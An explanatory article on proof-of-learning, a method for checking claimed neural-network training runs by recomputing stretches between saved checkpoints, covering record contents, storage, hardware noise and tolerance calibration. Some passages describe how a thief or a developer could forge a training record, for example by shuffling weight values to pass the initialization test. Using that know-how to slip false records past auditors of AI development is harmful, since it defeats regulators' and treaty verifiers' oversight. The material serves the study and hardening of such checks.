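# Proof-of-learning: checking a claimed training run by recomputing parts of it

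## What proof-of-learning is meant to establish

Proof-of-learning is a way to check a claim about how someone trained a neural network. During training, the party making the claim saves copies of the network at intervals and records the data used between one copy and the next. A second party later repeats parts of the computation and compares its results with the saved copies. The method goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The paper addresses the problem that a finished network is a file of numbers, which doesn't show who computed them or how much work that took. Someone who copies the file has the same numbers as the trainer, so having the file doesn't prove that someone trained the network.

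### How training produces a network

A neural network turns an input (a picture, say) into an output (a label) by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them little by little so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent. For each step, the trainer draws a small random sample of the training data, the batch, and computes the average loss over it. The gradient of that loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so the trainer moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

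$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla_{W_{i-1}} \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ stands for the weights before step $i$ and $W_i$ for the weights after it. $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$ is the average loss over the batch, $\nabla$ marks the gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the length of the move. Each batch takes items that earlier batches left unused, until the trainer has gone through the whole dataset once. That full pass is an epoch. To give a sense of the numbers: Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, which makes 390 steps to the epoch. They ran 200 epochs, so 78,000 steps in all. (That is a tiny run by the standards of large language models.)

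Many training programs use a more elaborate rule than this formula. The optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes, often keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in the next step. Those stored numbers are the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, therefore write a training step as a function with three inputs, which in the letters above comes to

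$$f(W_i, s_i, d_i) = (W_{i+1}, s_{i+1})$$

where $s$ is the optimizer state and $d$ the batch. Nothing else about the past enters, provided the settings and any random choices inside the step stay fixed. Give someone the weights, the optimizer state, the batch and the settings at step 40,000, and they can redo step 40,000 without having seen the 39,999 before it. Proof-of-learning rests on this property.

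A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and of the optimizer state, if there is one. Trainers save checkpoints anyway so they can resume after a crash or go back to an earlier version. The checkpoint interval, $k$, is the number of training steps between checkpoints. An update is the change in the weights from one checkpoint to the next, so it combines the effects of $k$ steps.

### Who checks whom, and why

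The prover claims to have carried out a training run, and the verifier checks that claim. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning with two situations in mind.

One use of proof-of-learning is to settle a dispute over who owns a model. Suppose a company trains a model, the weights leak or the company publishes them, and someone else claims the model as their own. The company is the prover, and a court or another legal body is the verifier. Both sides have the same final weights, but because the starting weights and the order of the batches were random, only the real trainer has information about the run that can't be recovered from the final weights. Jia and colleagues proposed using that information as evidence.

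In the other situation, a model owner spreads the training over machines that belong to other people. Each worker receives some batches, takes a few training steps and sends back new weights. A worker may have faulty hardware, or may send bad weights on purpose to wreck the run. Here the worker is the prover and the model owner is the verifier.

Much of the attention has since gone to another use of proof-of-learning, checking what an AI developer says about its own training run. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, already gave a regulator as an example of a verifier. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made the idea one component of a scheme for governments, which might want to enforce training rules on companies at home or check one another's compliance with a treaty. In that scheme,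 AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory, and the developer must produce a training record that would have led to those snapshots. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, narrowed the question to whether the weights came from training on the data that the developer declared. An auditor who knows what data a model was trained on can look for the relevant dangers, such as an ability to write cyber-exploits if the data included texts on writing them.

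According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such an audit could cover practically every property of the run, including architecture, settings and data, provided the developer hands the whole record to a data center that both sides trust. The idea has also reached scientific publishing. In *SciCheck*, by Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), one scientist spot-checks another's training run. Liu and Sharma want machine-learning researchers to publish certificates for their papers that outsiders can test.

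### One check from start to finish

The verifier recomputes short stretches of the run, each starting from a checkpoint in the record, because repeating the whole run would be too expensive and would not reliably reproduce the same weights. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely repeated whole runs would have to spend as much on computing as all the AI developers together. Nguyen and colleagues stress that two runs from different random starting weights end with different but equally good weights. Even with the same starting weights and batches, small differences between chips and software libraries build up over a long run until the final weights are far apart, though they stay small over a short stretch.

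In the protocol of Jia and colleagues, the prover encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. When someone disputes the claim, the verifier first examines the starting weights, which must look like random values of the declared kind or come with an accepted record of their own. It then measures the size of every update and picks the few largest in each epoch. For each of these it obtains the data, compares the data with the signatures in the record, loads the checkpoint $W_t$ from which the update starts, and trains for $k$ steps with the recorded batches and settings. The result is the verifier's own version of the next checkpoint, $W'_{t+k}$. The update passes if

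$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance, an allowance for hardware noise. One failure is enough to reject the whole record. The procedure presupposes a verifier whom the prover can trust, because the verifier gets to see data and intermediate models that the prover may want to keep private.

### The two cost conditions

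Jia and colleagues set two requirements on cost. Write $C_T$ for what the prover spends on training, $C_V$ for what the verifier spends on checking, and $C_A$ for what an attacker spends on any other way of getting a record accepted. These amounts vary from run to run, so the requirements concern their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$$

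In words, checking must not cost more than training, and forging must not cost less than training.

The requirement on checking is harder to meet by a wide margin than it looks. The name proof-of-learning echoes proof-of-work, the family of puzzles behind Bitcoin, where finding a solution takes enormous computation and confirming it takes almost none. But recomputing a training step takes as much computation as the original step, so the verifier saves work only by skipping steps. If it recomputes $Q$ updates of $k$ steps each in an epoch of $S$ steps, it does $Qk/S$ of the training work. Read literally, the inequality would allow a verifier to redo the whole run, which would defeat the purpose. Jia and colleagues say elsewhere in their list of goals that checking should ideally take less computation than training, and Choi and colleagues, who have in mind auditors with many models to inspect,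 ask for it to take much less.

The requirement on forging still allows a thief to train a model from scratch and keep an honest record of it. Jia and colleagues accept this, since a thief who does all the computation of training gains nothing from the theft. They want to stop forgers who get a record past the verifier with less computation than training takes. They did not prove that such forgery is impossible, but they conjectured that working backwards from the final weights by numerical root-finding takes at least as much computation as training forwards. In their experiments, several less computationally demanding strategies also failed. Later attackers succeeded, so the protocol as first published does not meet its own second condition.

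This condition also fits the newer use poorly, because it protects against people who want to save computation. A developer who trained on forbidden data has already done the computation for the run, and might well do as much again to produce a convincing false account of it. Choi and colleagues state formally that proof-of-learning has to withstand only forgers who use less computation than the original run did, whereas an auditor of training data needs protection against every forger whose computation is feasible.

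### Valid updates and precedence

A verifier who accepts a record accepts two separate claims, which Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) distinguished in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The first is that the recorded updates are valid, meaning that gradient descent, run on the stated data with the stated settings, leads from each checkpoint to the next. The second is precedence, meaning that the record came from training the model and was not constructed afterwards by someone who already had the final weights.

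A record can fail because its updates are invalid or because it misrepresents where the run began. In the first case, a thief might invent a series of checkpoints that ends in the stolen weights and hope that the verifier tests too few of them to notice. Recomputing an invalid update exposes the fraud. In the second case, the thief might train the stolen model for a few more steps and record those steps faithfully. The verifier can recompute every update without finding anything wrong, but the thief claims that the run began from a lucky set of random weights when it began from the owner's finished model. Jia and colleagues raised this case themselves, and it is why their verifier examines the starting weights.

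How much each part matters depends on the use. For outsourced work, validity is almost all that matters, because the worker is producing new weights and has almost nothing from which to construct a record backwards. In an ownership dispute, the question is who came first, and valid updates matter only as a way to settle it. For audits, Choi and colleagues use a similar pair of requirements. "Faithfulness" means that the checkpoints could have come from the declared training, which is close to validity. "Uniqueness" means that the developer cannot find a second dataset from which honest training would also arrive at the same weights. This goes beyond precedence, since a developer could look for a second dataset before the real run has finished.

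### What the forger knows

How much computation it takes to forge a proof depends on what the attacker has, and researchers assume the attacker has a lot. Jia and colleagues assume access to the final weights, the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and its settings, and the full training dataset, which the attacker may also alter. Fang and colleagues add the verifier's settings: the tolerance, the number of updates it will recompute and the rule by which it picks them. They keep the dataset assumption for comparison, though their own attacks don't need it. The attacker does not have the original run's intermediate checkpoints or its randomness (the starting weights, the order of the batches, the random seeds and the noise of the particular chips).

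These assumptions are sensible for a stolen or published model. Theft or publication exposes the weights and architecture, and training datasets are often public. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law might prescribe the verifier's settings, which would make them public too. A check that worked only while its settings were secret would also be a poor basis for a court ruling.

The assumptions fit an audit much less well. In an audit, the party with a motive to forge is the developer, who did the original run and has all of its checkpoints and seeds, so the secrets that were supposed to distinguish the real trainer from an impostor don't help. Choi and colleagues therefore define their forger as someone who has the true dataset, settings and checkpoints and wants to pass off a different dataset as the real one. They and Shavit assume that such a forger will lie only if it expects to get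 away with it, so the verifier needs only a high chance of catching a lie.

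## Recording a training run so that it can be recomputed

To repeat a stretch of training, a verifier needs everything that went into it, which Jia and colleagues divide into the weights, the batch indices, signatures of the data, and the settings. The prover's program records the last three at every training step, since they take little space, and saves the weights only at every $k$-th step. This logging doesn't change the training itself. Shortly before the name proof-of-learning appeared, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described a record of checkpoints, data indices, data hashes and settings from which a verifier could check chosen stretches of a run.

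### What each part is for

The verifier can start from one saved checkpoint, recompute the training steps up to the next, and compare the resulting weights with those saved there. Without the saved weights, it would have to repeat the whole run before it could compare anything.

The batch indices record which dataset items went into each batch. A verifier who had the data but not these indices would compute gradients from the wrong batches, end up with different weights and have no way to tell the mismatch from fraud. The verifier couldn't find the right batches by trial and error either. In the ResNet-20 run, there are more than $10^{385}$ ways to pick a single batch of 128 from the 50,000 images.

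An index such as "picture 4,017" only identifies an item by number, so the prover could later supply a different picture under that number. The data signatures prevent this. Each signature is a hash, a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. Jia and colleagues warn that without the hashes, a cheating prover could publish a series of made-up checkpoints first and then look for data that would produce the updates between them.

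Their paper asks for a hash of each batch. The code that Jia and colleagues released does something weaker: it computes one hash over all the pictures in the dataset and leaves out the labels. A prover could therefore relabel the pictures afterwards without changing the hash, and a verifier who wants to check a single batch against it needs the whole dataset. (It is research code, and both problems are easy to fix.)

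The settings cover the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and numbers such as the learning rate, which often changes during a run. In the ResNet-20 code, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its initial value after epoch 100 and to a hundredth after epoch 150. A verifier who recomputed a step from epoch 160 at the initial rate would move the weights a hundred times too far and reject an honest record.

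The record should also cover random choices made inside a step. The cleverhans blog post *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (2022), from the group behind the protocol, includes sources of randomness in the record, and Choi and colleagues want the random seeds and possibly details of the hardware and software. Jia and colleagues' released code is again incomplete. It crops and flips the pictures at random during training but saves no seed, so a verifier who runs it sees differently cropped pictures from the prover's. Some of the difference that the code then measures comes from the missing seed rather than from hardware.

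Sometimes a third party fixes much of the record in advance. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a provider trains a model on request and a committee audits the work, the published task determines the batch schedule. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which is meant for blockchains, the task also supplies the starting weights and the random seed. The provider or prover then adds little to the record except the checkpoints.

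### Why the optimizer's state has to be there

With plain gradient descent, the weights and the batch are enough to redo a step. Most large language models train with Adam or a close relative of it, and then they aren't. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

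$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero ($\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$, and likewise for $v$), and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ reflects roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ roughly the last thousand.

Suppose the prover saved only the weights at step 40,000. The verifier loads them and starts Adam afresh, with $m$ and $v$ at zero. After bias correction, its first step has $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so the fraction in Adam's update is almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and every weight moves by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. In the prover's step 40,001, by contrast, weights moved by different amounts. For example, a weight whose gradient had kept changing sign had an $m$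 near zero and hardly moved. The verifier therefore gets different weights even though the prover was honest. Training for longer doesn't fix this, because the verifier's weights have already diverged from the prover's by the time the averages fill up.

In their paper, Jia and colleagues include only the settings as auxiliary information and count only the weights when calculating storage. But their code also saves the optimizer's state and the position in the learning-rate schedule with every checkpoint. It has to save the optimizer's state because the image classifiers were trained with momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which applies proof-of-learning to a proposed public trust for training data, lists the optimizer's state as part of the record.

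Thinking Machines' *Saving and Loading*, the documentation for a commercial training service, describes two ways to save a model during training. A quick save stores the weights, which are enough to run the model. A larger save also stores the optimizer's state, so training can fully resume from it. A developer who trained with Adam and kept only the smaller files can't use them as a training record.

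### The checkpoint interval and the storage bill

Shortening the interval between checkpoints increases the number that must be stored. With a longer interval, hardware noise builds up over more steps, so the verifier has to accept larger differences from the recorded checkpoint. Each recomputed update also takes more computation, since the verifier must run all $k$ of its steps.

With $E$ epochs of $S$ steps, the checkpoints take

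$$\frac{E S}{k}\,|W|$$

where $|W|$ is the size of one checkpoint. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters, which at 4 bytes each (32-bit numbers) makes 1.08 MB. The run of 200 epochs has 78,000 steps, so $k = 10$ gives 7,800 checkpoints and about 8.4 GB. The momentum values roughly double that. Next to this, the rest of the record is small: at 8 bytes per index the list of batches takes 80 MB, and a 32-byte hash for every batch adds 2.5 MB.

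For a model with 70 billion parameters trained with Adam, one checkpoint takes 840 GB, assuming 12 bytes per parameter (4 each for the weight, $m$ and $v$). To keep the comparison simple, we assume the same 78,000 steps.

| Checkpoint interval $k$ | Checkpoints | ResNet-20, weights only | 70 billion parameters, with Adam's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 66 PB |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 6.6 PB |
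| 390 (one ResNet-20 epoch) | 200 | 216 MB | 168 TB |
| 2,000 | 39 | 42 MB | 33 TB |

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. At $k = 10$, write speed is a problem as well as disk space. If each step took ten seconds, the prover would have to write 8.4 GB every second for the whole run. So large models need intervals of hundreds or thousands of steps. Choi and colleagues saved their 18,000-step GPT-2 run every 1,000 steps. Jia and colleagues use one checkpoint per epoch as their baseline, arguing that trainers commonly save that often anyway. In their experiments, the reproduction error at that interval was still well below the distance between two unrelated models.

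There are several ways to reduce the storage needed. Jia and colleagues store the weights as 16-bit numbers, which halves the space and, they report, adds minimal error. Choi and colleagues suggest keeping a coarse record and refining it on request. The prover repeats a chosen stretch of training on its own machines and saves more closely spaced checkpoints, and the verifier picks among those. Because hardware noise affects the prover as well, the repeated stretch will end near the recorded checkpoint but not exactly on it.

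Nguyen and colleagues measured how much storage a prover saves by fixing its record one epoch at a time. For a simple network of 300,000 parameters, keeping every checkpoint until verification took 2,312 MB, while working epoch by epoch took 140 MB at its peak. For a convolutional network (the usual type for images) of the same size, the figures were 292 MB and 60 MB. The saving depends on someone deciding early which stretches of training the verifier will check, because the prover can safely delete a checkpoint only when nobody will ask for it.

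Liu and Sharma go furthest, trying to do without the long series of checkpoints. At every step, their program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix, hashes the much smaller result, and adds the hash to a signed chain, along with hashes of the optimizer's state and the batch. During training, it repeats randomly chosen steps and frees the memory it held for the others. With this method, training a language model of 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. However, the verifier has to trust software that runs on the prover's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the prover can't forge or alter what it does, which is a strong assumption if the prover is a well-funded developer with a motive to cheat.

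### Encrypting, signing and dating the record

A thief could copy a training record and present it as their own. In Jia and colleagues' protocol, the prover therefore encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, a published number that lets anyone encrypt a message that only the verifier can decrypt. The prover then signs the encrypted record with its own private key, which ties the record to the prover, and publishes it with a timestamp or on a public ledger. The date prevents someone else from claiming to have published the same record first, though it doesn't by itself settle who owns the model. In a dispute, the verifier checks the signature, decrypts the record and begins checking the training run.

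The prover may also publish just the signature and keep the record at home. For a record of several petabytes nothing else is realistic.

Encryption protects the record only until the check begins, because the verifier has to decrypt the weights to train from them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* points out this problem and proposes that the trust either check the record itself in secret or hire outsiders who are legally bound to secrecy.

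Jia and colleagues considered storing a 32-byte hash of each checkpoint instead of the full weights, but decided against it. The verifier's recomputed weights differ slightly from the recorded ones, and slightly different weights have completely different hashes, so the verifier can't distinguish a near match from a forgery by comparing hashes. The verifier also needs the actual weights to start recomputing from. Hashes are still useful for keeping the prover from changing the record later. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, the prover publishes a hash of every checkpoint and hands over the weights only for those the verifier requests. The verifier then uses the hashes to confirm that these are the recorded weights. The prover has less to publish this way, but must still store every full checkpoint.

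A hash tree shortens the published part further. The prover hashes each item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To show later that an item was in the tree, the prover reveals the item and one hash for each level, about 17 for 78,000 items. *OVIG* uses a hash tree for the weights and optimizer states, so the provider can't alter them after learning which stretches the committee has picked.

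### Data signed now and shown later

Hashes also let a prover keep its dataset private at first. The prover publishes the hashes of the batches with the record and reveals a batch only when the verifier wants to recompute a step that used it. Jia and colleagues call this lazy verification. The prover has to keep a copy of the dataset for as long as the verifier might check the run.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* proposes a hash tree over the data for the same purpose and argues that the prover may need to disclose only a small part of the data. Whether that is true depends heavily on the number of epochs. If the verifier recomputes $Q$ updates of $k$ steps in each epoch, then according to Jia and colleagues it can expect to see this share of the dataset:

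$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

For the ResNet-20 run with $k = 10$ and a single update per epoch, the verifier sees more than 99 percent of the data, because each epoch shuffles the data again and 200 small samples cover nearly all of it. Even with $k = 1$, the verifier sees about 40 percent. For such runs, lazy verification delays the disclosure but does little to limit it. It limits disclosure more for language models, which are often trained on their data only about once. In a run like Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, which took slightly less than one epoch, a verifier who recomputed one of the 18 stretches would see around 6 percent of the data.

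### Checking the starting weights

The record described so far does not stop a thief from training a stolen model a little further and presenting the stolen weights as a lucky initialization. A thief with the finished ResNet-20 weights would need only one more epoch, which is 390 steps and half a percent of the computation in the original run. The thief could record those steps honestly, with real, properly hashed data and the true settings, and lie only about where the first checkpoint came from.

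So the verifier tests whether the first checkpoint looks like a random draw. The prover must declare how it drew the weights, choosing from a public list of standard methods. These methods draw each layer's weights from a bell curve or a uniform range centred on zero, with a width that depends on the size of the layer. For each layer, the verifier applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two curves:

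$$D = \max_x \left| F_n(x) - F(x) \right|$$

$F_n(x)$ is the share of the layer's weights that are no larger than $x$, and $F(x)$ is the share that the declared method would give on average. The test uses the gap between the two to compute a p-value, the probability that weights drawn with the declared method would produce a gap at least this large. The verifier rejects the record if any layer's p-value is below 0.01.

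Training distorts these distributions almost at once. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the test rejected ResNet-20 after an average of 7 updates (with a standard deviation of nearly 4), when its accuracy was 10.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It rejected ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on pictures of 100 kinds of object, after a single update. A finished model therefore cannot pass unaltered. The test also rejected weights obtained by running training backwards. When Jia and colleagues undid all 50 steps of a ResNet-20's training, the lowest p-value for the resulting weights was around $10^{-28}$.

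A test this strict also rejects some honest provers. The released code makes 21 tests on ResNet-20, and if each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest draw fails at least one of them about 19 percent of the time. The threshold needs correcting for multiple tests even if the layers are independent, because false alarms still accumulate, although Jia and colleagues say it needs correcting only if they are not. A prover can avoid a false alarm by running the test before training and drawing again if it fails. The code also skips the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and start from fixed values that a verifier could check directly.

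The more serious weakness is that the test checks only how often each value occurs in a layer. Shuffling those values among the layer's connections doesn't change the result, so a forger is free to choose an arrangement close to the stolen weights. For this reason, Choi and colleagues consider such statistical checks too loose. They propose that the prover derive the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, which leaves the prover almost no choice over them.

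### Models that start from other models

Honest developers often start from a finished model instead of random weights and train it further on new data (fine-tuning). Their first checkpoint then fails the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, just as a thief's does. Jia and colleagues therefore require a prover who starts from an existing model to attach that model's previously published record. That record may depend on an earlier one, forming a chain back to a run that began with random weights. The verifier keeps a list of records it has already accepted, so it needs to check a popular base model only once.

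The chain also works against the thief, because the owner's finished model now needs a record of its own and the thief doesn't have one. By attaching the owner's published record, the thief would in effect admit where the model came from.

Longer chains are more likely to be rejected even when every record is honest, because the verifier accepts the last model only if every record in the chain passes, so the probabilities multiply. If an honest record passes 99 times in 100, an honest chain of ten passes about 90 percent of the time, and with 95 in 100 it passes about 60 percent of the time. Missing records are probably a bigger obstacle in practice. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model whose developer never published a training record has no earlier record to attach, and the protocol rejects their work however carefully they recorded it.

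## Measuring hardware noise and setting the tolerance

Even if the record is complete and the prover is honest, the verifier's recomputed weights will differ a little from the recorded ones, because two machines rarely do the same arithmetic in the same order. Before using the test $d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$, the verifier has to find out how large these differences get.

### Why the same step gives different weights

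Training programs store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Shorter formats round away the added 1 at smaller values. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, 256 + 1 gives 256.

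The gradient for a single weight is a sum over everything in the batch. A GPU, the kind of chip that most training runs on, divides this sum among thousands of threads. In some routines, each thread adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which threads finish first, and the same chip can give slightly different results on consecutive runs. Other routines fix the order, but software libraries choose among several routines for the same operation to suit the chip, so a verifier with a newer GPU may get a different fixed order.

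Much of the recent work on this noise concerns checking the answers of finished language models, which involves the same kind of arithmetic as a training step. *TOPLOC* (2025), a scheme for such checks, attributes the noise to how operations are scheduled, algebraic rewrites that speed up a calculation, and splitting large matrices across several GPUs. According to *DiFR* (2025), another such scheme, the version of CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform) also matters. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how to reproduce GPU results exactly, traces much of the noise to the way specialized hardware units add up intermediate results. Outsiders often don't fully know how these units work, so a verifier can't simply calculate what another chip would have produced.

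*DiFR* also describes a complication in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can depend on what else is in the batch. The training record fixes the batch, which removes that cause of variation. But when two sub-networks score almost equally, a rounding difference could presumably still change which one is chosen, and the resulting difference would no longer be tiny.

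### How far honest runs drift apart

Differences also carry over from one step to the next. Write $e_t$ for the difference between two runs' weights at step $t$. While $e_t$ is small, plain gradient descent changes it roughly as follows:

$$e_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, e_t + \zeta_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (its curvature), and $\zeta_t$ is the new rounding difference from this step. The old difference shrinks where the loss curves gently upwards, and grows where the loss curves downwards or its upward curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. Growth of 0.1 percent per step adds up to a harmless 1 percent over 10 steps, but over 10,000 steps it multiplies the difference by about 22,000.

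In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how this drift affected the behaviour of a language model with a billion parameters. They took a published training run of 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and repeated it twice on H200 GPUs, with the same code, the same data order and bit-for-bit identical starting weights. They then gave the original and the reruns the same safety training and recorded how often each model answered each of 3,212 harmful prompts. These rates had a correlation of 0.985 between copies of one run that differed only in the order of the safety-training examples, and 0.814 between runs from different random seeds. The two reruns had correlations of 0.839 and 0.842 with the original and 0.851 with each other, although they shared their hardware and software. Repeating the run therefore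 changed the model's behaviour almost as much as changing the seed. These figures can't be used directly to set a tolerance, because they compare behaviour and the tolerance is a distance between weights.

Counts of changed answers don't supply that distance either. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) counts a test problem as divergent if a language model's answers on any two of three GPU types (A100, L40S and H100) differ in even one token. This count suits users who want identical answers. One changed token changes the rest of the answer, so the count shows how often noise matters but not how large it was, which a verifier of training needs to know.

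### Reproduction error and reference distance

Jia and colleagues measure the size with two quantities. The reproduction error is the distance between the recorded checkpoint and the recomputed one:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) = d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k})$$

The reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between the final weights of two independent training runs. They share the architecture, the dataset and the method for drawing starting weights, but they start from different random weights and use different batches. Two strangers who each trained the same kind of model would end up about this far apart. The calibration rule places the tolerance between the two:

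$$\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

The rule uses the largest reproduction error because the error on every honest stretch must fall below the tolerance. Jia and colleagues also want that error to be far smaller than the reference distance.

For ResNet-20 and its picture dataset, CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues measured a reference distance of 71.4 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. Fang and colleagues got nearly the same figure, 71.5, and found that the finished weights themselves have a length of 55.5. For two vectors of equal length at an angle $\theta$,

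$$d^2 = 2\,\|W\|^2 (1 - \cos\theta)$$

and with these numbers $\cos\theta$ comes to 0.17. So two independent runs point in largely unrelated directions, and a reproduction error close to $d_{\text{ref}}$ means that the recomputation has lost nearly all connection with the record.

Jia and colleagues then recomputed the run in three ways, always with the recorded starting weights and batches. In the first test, they recomputed single steps, each from its own recorded checkpoint. In the second, they repeated all 78,000 steps from the start. In the third, they did the same using the optional deterministic operations in PyTorch, a widely used training library. The table shows the largest reproduction error as a fraction of the reference distance.

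| Measure of distance | Reference distance | Single steps | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ (sum of all differences) | 27,205 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| $\ell_2$ (straight-line distance) | 71.4 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (largest single difference) | 2.68 | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Cosine distance ($1 - \cos\theta$) | 0.83 | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.46 |

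Repeating the whole run produced a model whose $\ell_2$ distance from the original was 95.5 percent of the distance between unrelated models (the reference distance), so no tolerance could tell a repeated run from an unrelated model. Deterministic operations lowered the figure to 56.9 percent, but they slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-50, the larger classifier, they didn't reduce the error. When only single steps are recomputed, the hardware noise is about a thousand times smaller than the reference distance.

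These numbers probably overstate the hardware noise, because the released code doesn't save the seed for its random cropping. The missing seed might also explain why so much error remained with deterministic operations. Jia and colleagues, writing about ResNet-50, instead suspect sources of randomness that PyTorch's deterministic option doesn't cover. The finding about whole runs still holds, because Chang and colleagues' reruns drifted apart even though they had no unsaved random choices.

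On the ResNet-20 figures, the calibration rule permits any tolerance between 0.001 and 1 times the reference distance. The upper limit is especially weak, since a single update covers only a small part of the distance that a whole run travels, and a tolerance near $d_{\text{ref}}$ would accept almost any weights as the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues suggest setting $\delta$ to the average size of a few gradient updates. Fang and colleagues set it by hand to 0.008 of the reference distance for their experiments.

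### Why entropy grows with every step

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for checking short stretches instead of whole runs. They add a noise term $z_t$ to the training step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_t + z_t$$

They measure the uncertainty from this noise by its entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe which outcome occurred. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

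Once the weights $W_t$, the batch and the settings are known, only the noise in the next step is uncertain, so the step adds $H(z_t)$ bits. Jia and colleagues assume that the noise terms are independent of one another and identically distributed, meaning that the noise at step 5 follows the same probabilities as the noise at step 70,000. Every step then adds the same amount, and after $T$ steps the noise has contributed

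$$H(z_0) + H(z_1) + \dots + H(z_{T-1}) = T \cdot H(z_0)$$

The proof-of-learning paper proves that the entropy of a training run grows linearly with the number of steps. If each step added just one bit of noise, the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run could follow $2^{78{,}000}$ different paths, and nobody could expect a rerun to follow the same one. Starting from a recorded checkpoint removes the uncertainty accumulated before it, so the verifier faces only $k \cdot H(z_0)$ bits, where $k$ is the number of steps recomputed and $H(z_0)$ is the entropy of one step's noise.

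The theorem explains why long runs don't repeat exactly, but it can't be used to set a tolerance, because entropy measures how many paths are possible, not how far apart they are. If the last digit of one weight flickered at random at every step, with no further effect, entropy would still grow linearly, but the weights would barely differ between runs. The verifier has to measure how quickly paths separate, because that depends on the curvature of the loss.

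The theorem depends less on the assumption of identical noise than it seems to. Without it, the total is still the sum of all the $H(z_t)$, which keeps growing as long as the steps are noisy, though no longer at a constant rate. The assumption matters much more for the tolerance, because one value of $\delta$ can serve the whole run if noise is the same at every step.

### Noise that changes during training

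Fang and colleagues call this assumption oversimplified and see no reason why one fixed tolerance should suit every training step. They define a verifier's strategy as a series of tolerances, one per step, each of which may depend on the current weights and settings.

The noise should vary with the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient together with any rounding error in it. When the learning rate falls to a hundredth, as it does late in the ResNet-20 run, new rounding errors should move the weights much less. Jia and colleagues saw little sign of this when they varied the learning rate with $k = 12$. The reproduction error rose sharply only at a learning rate of 1, where they suspect training becomes unstable. However, randomly cropped pictures could have masked the effect.

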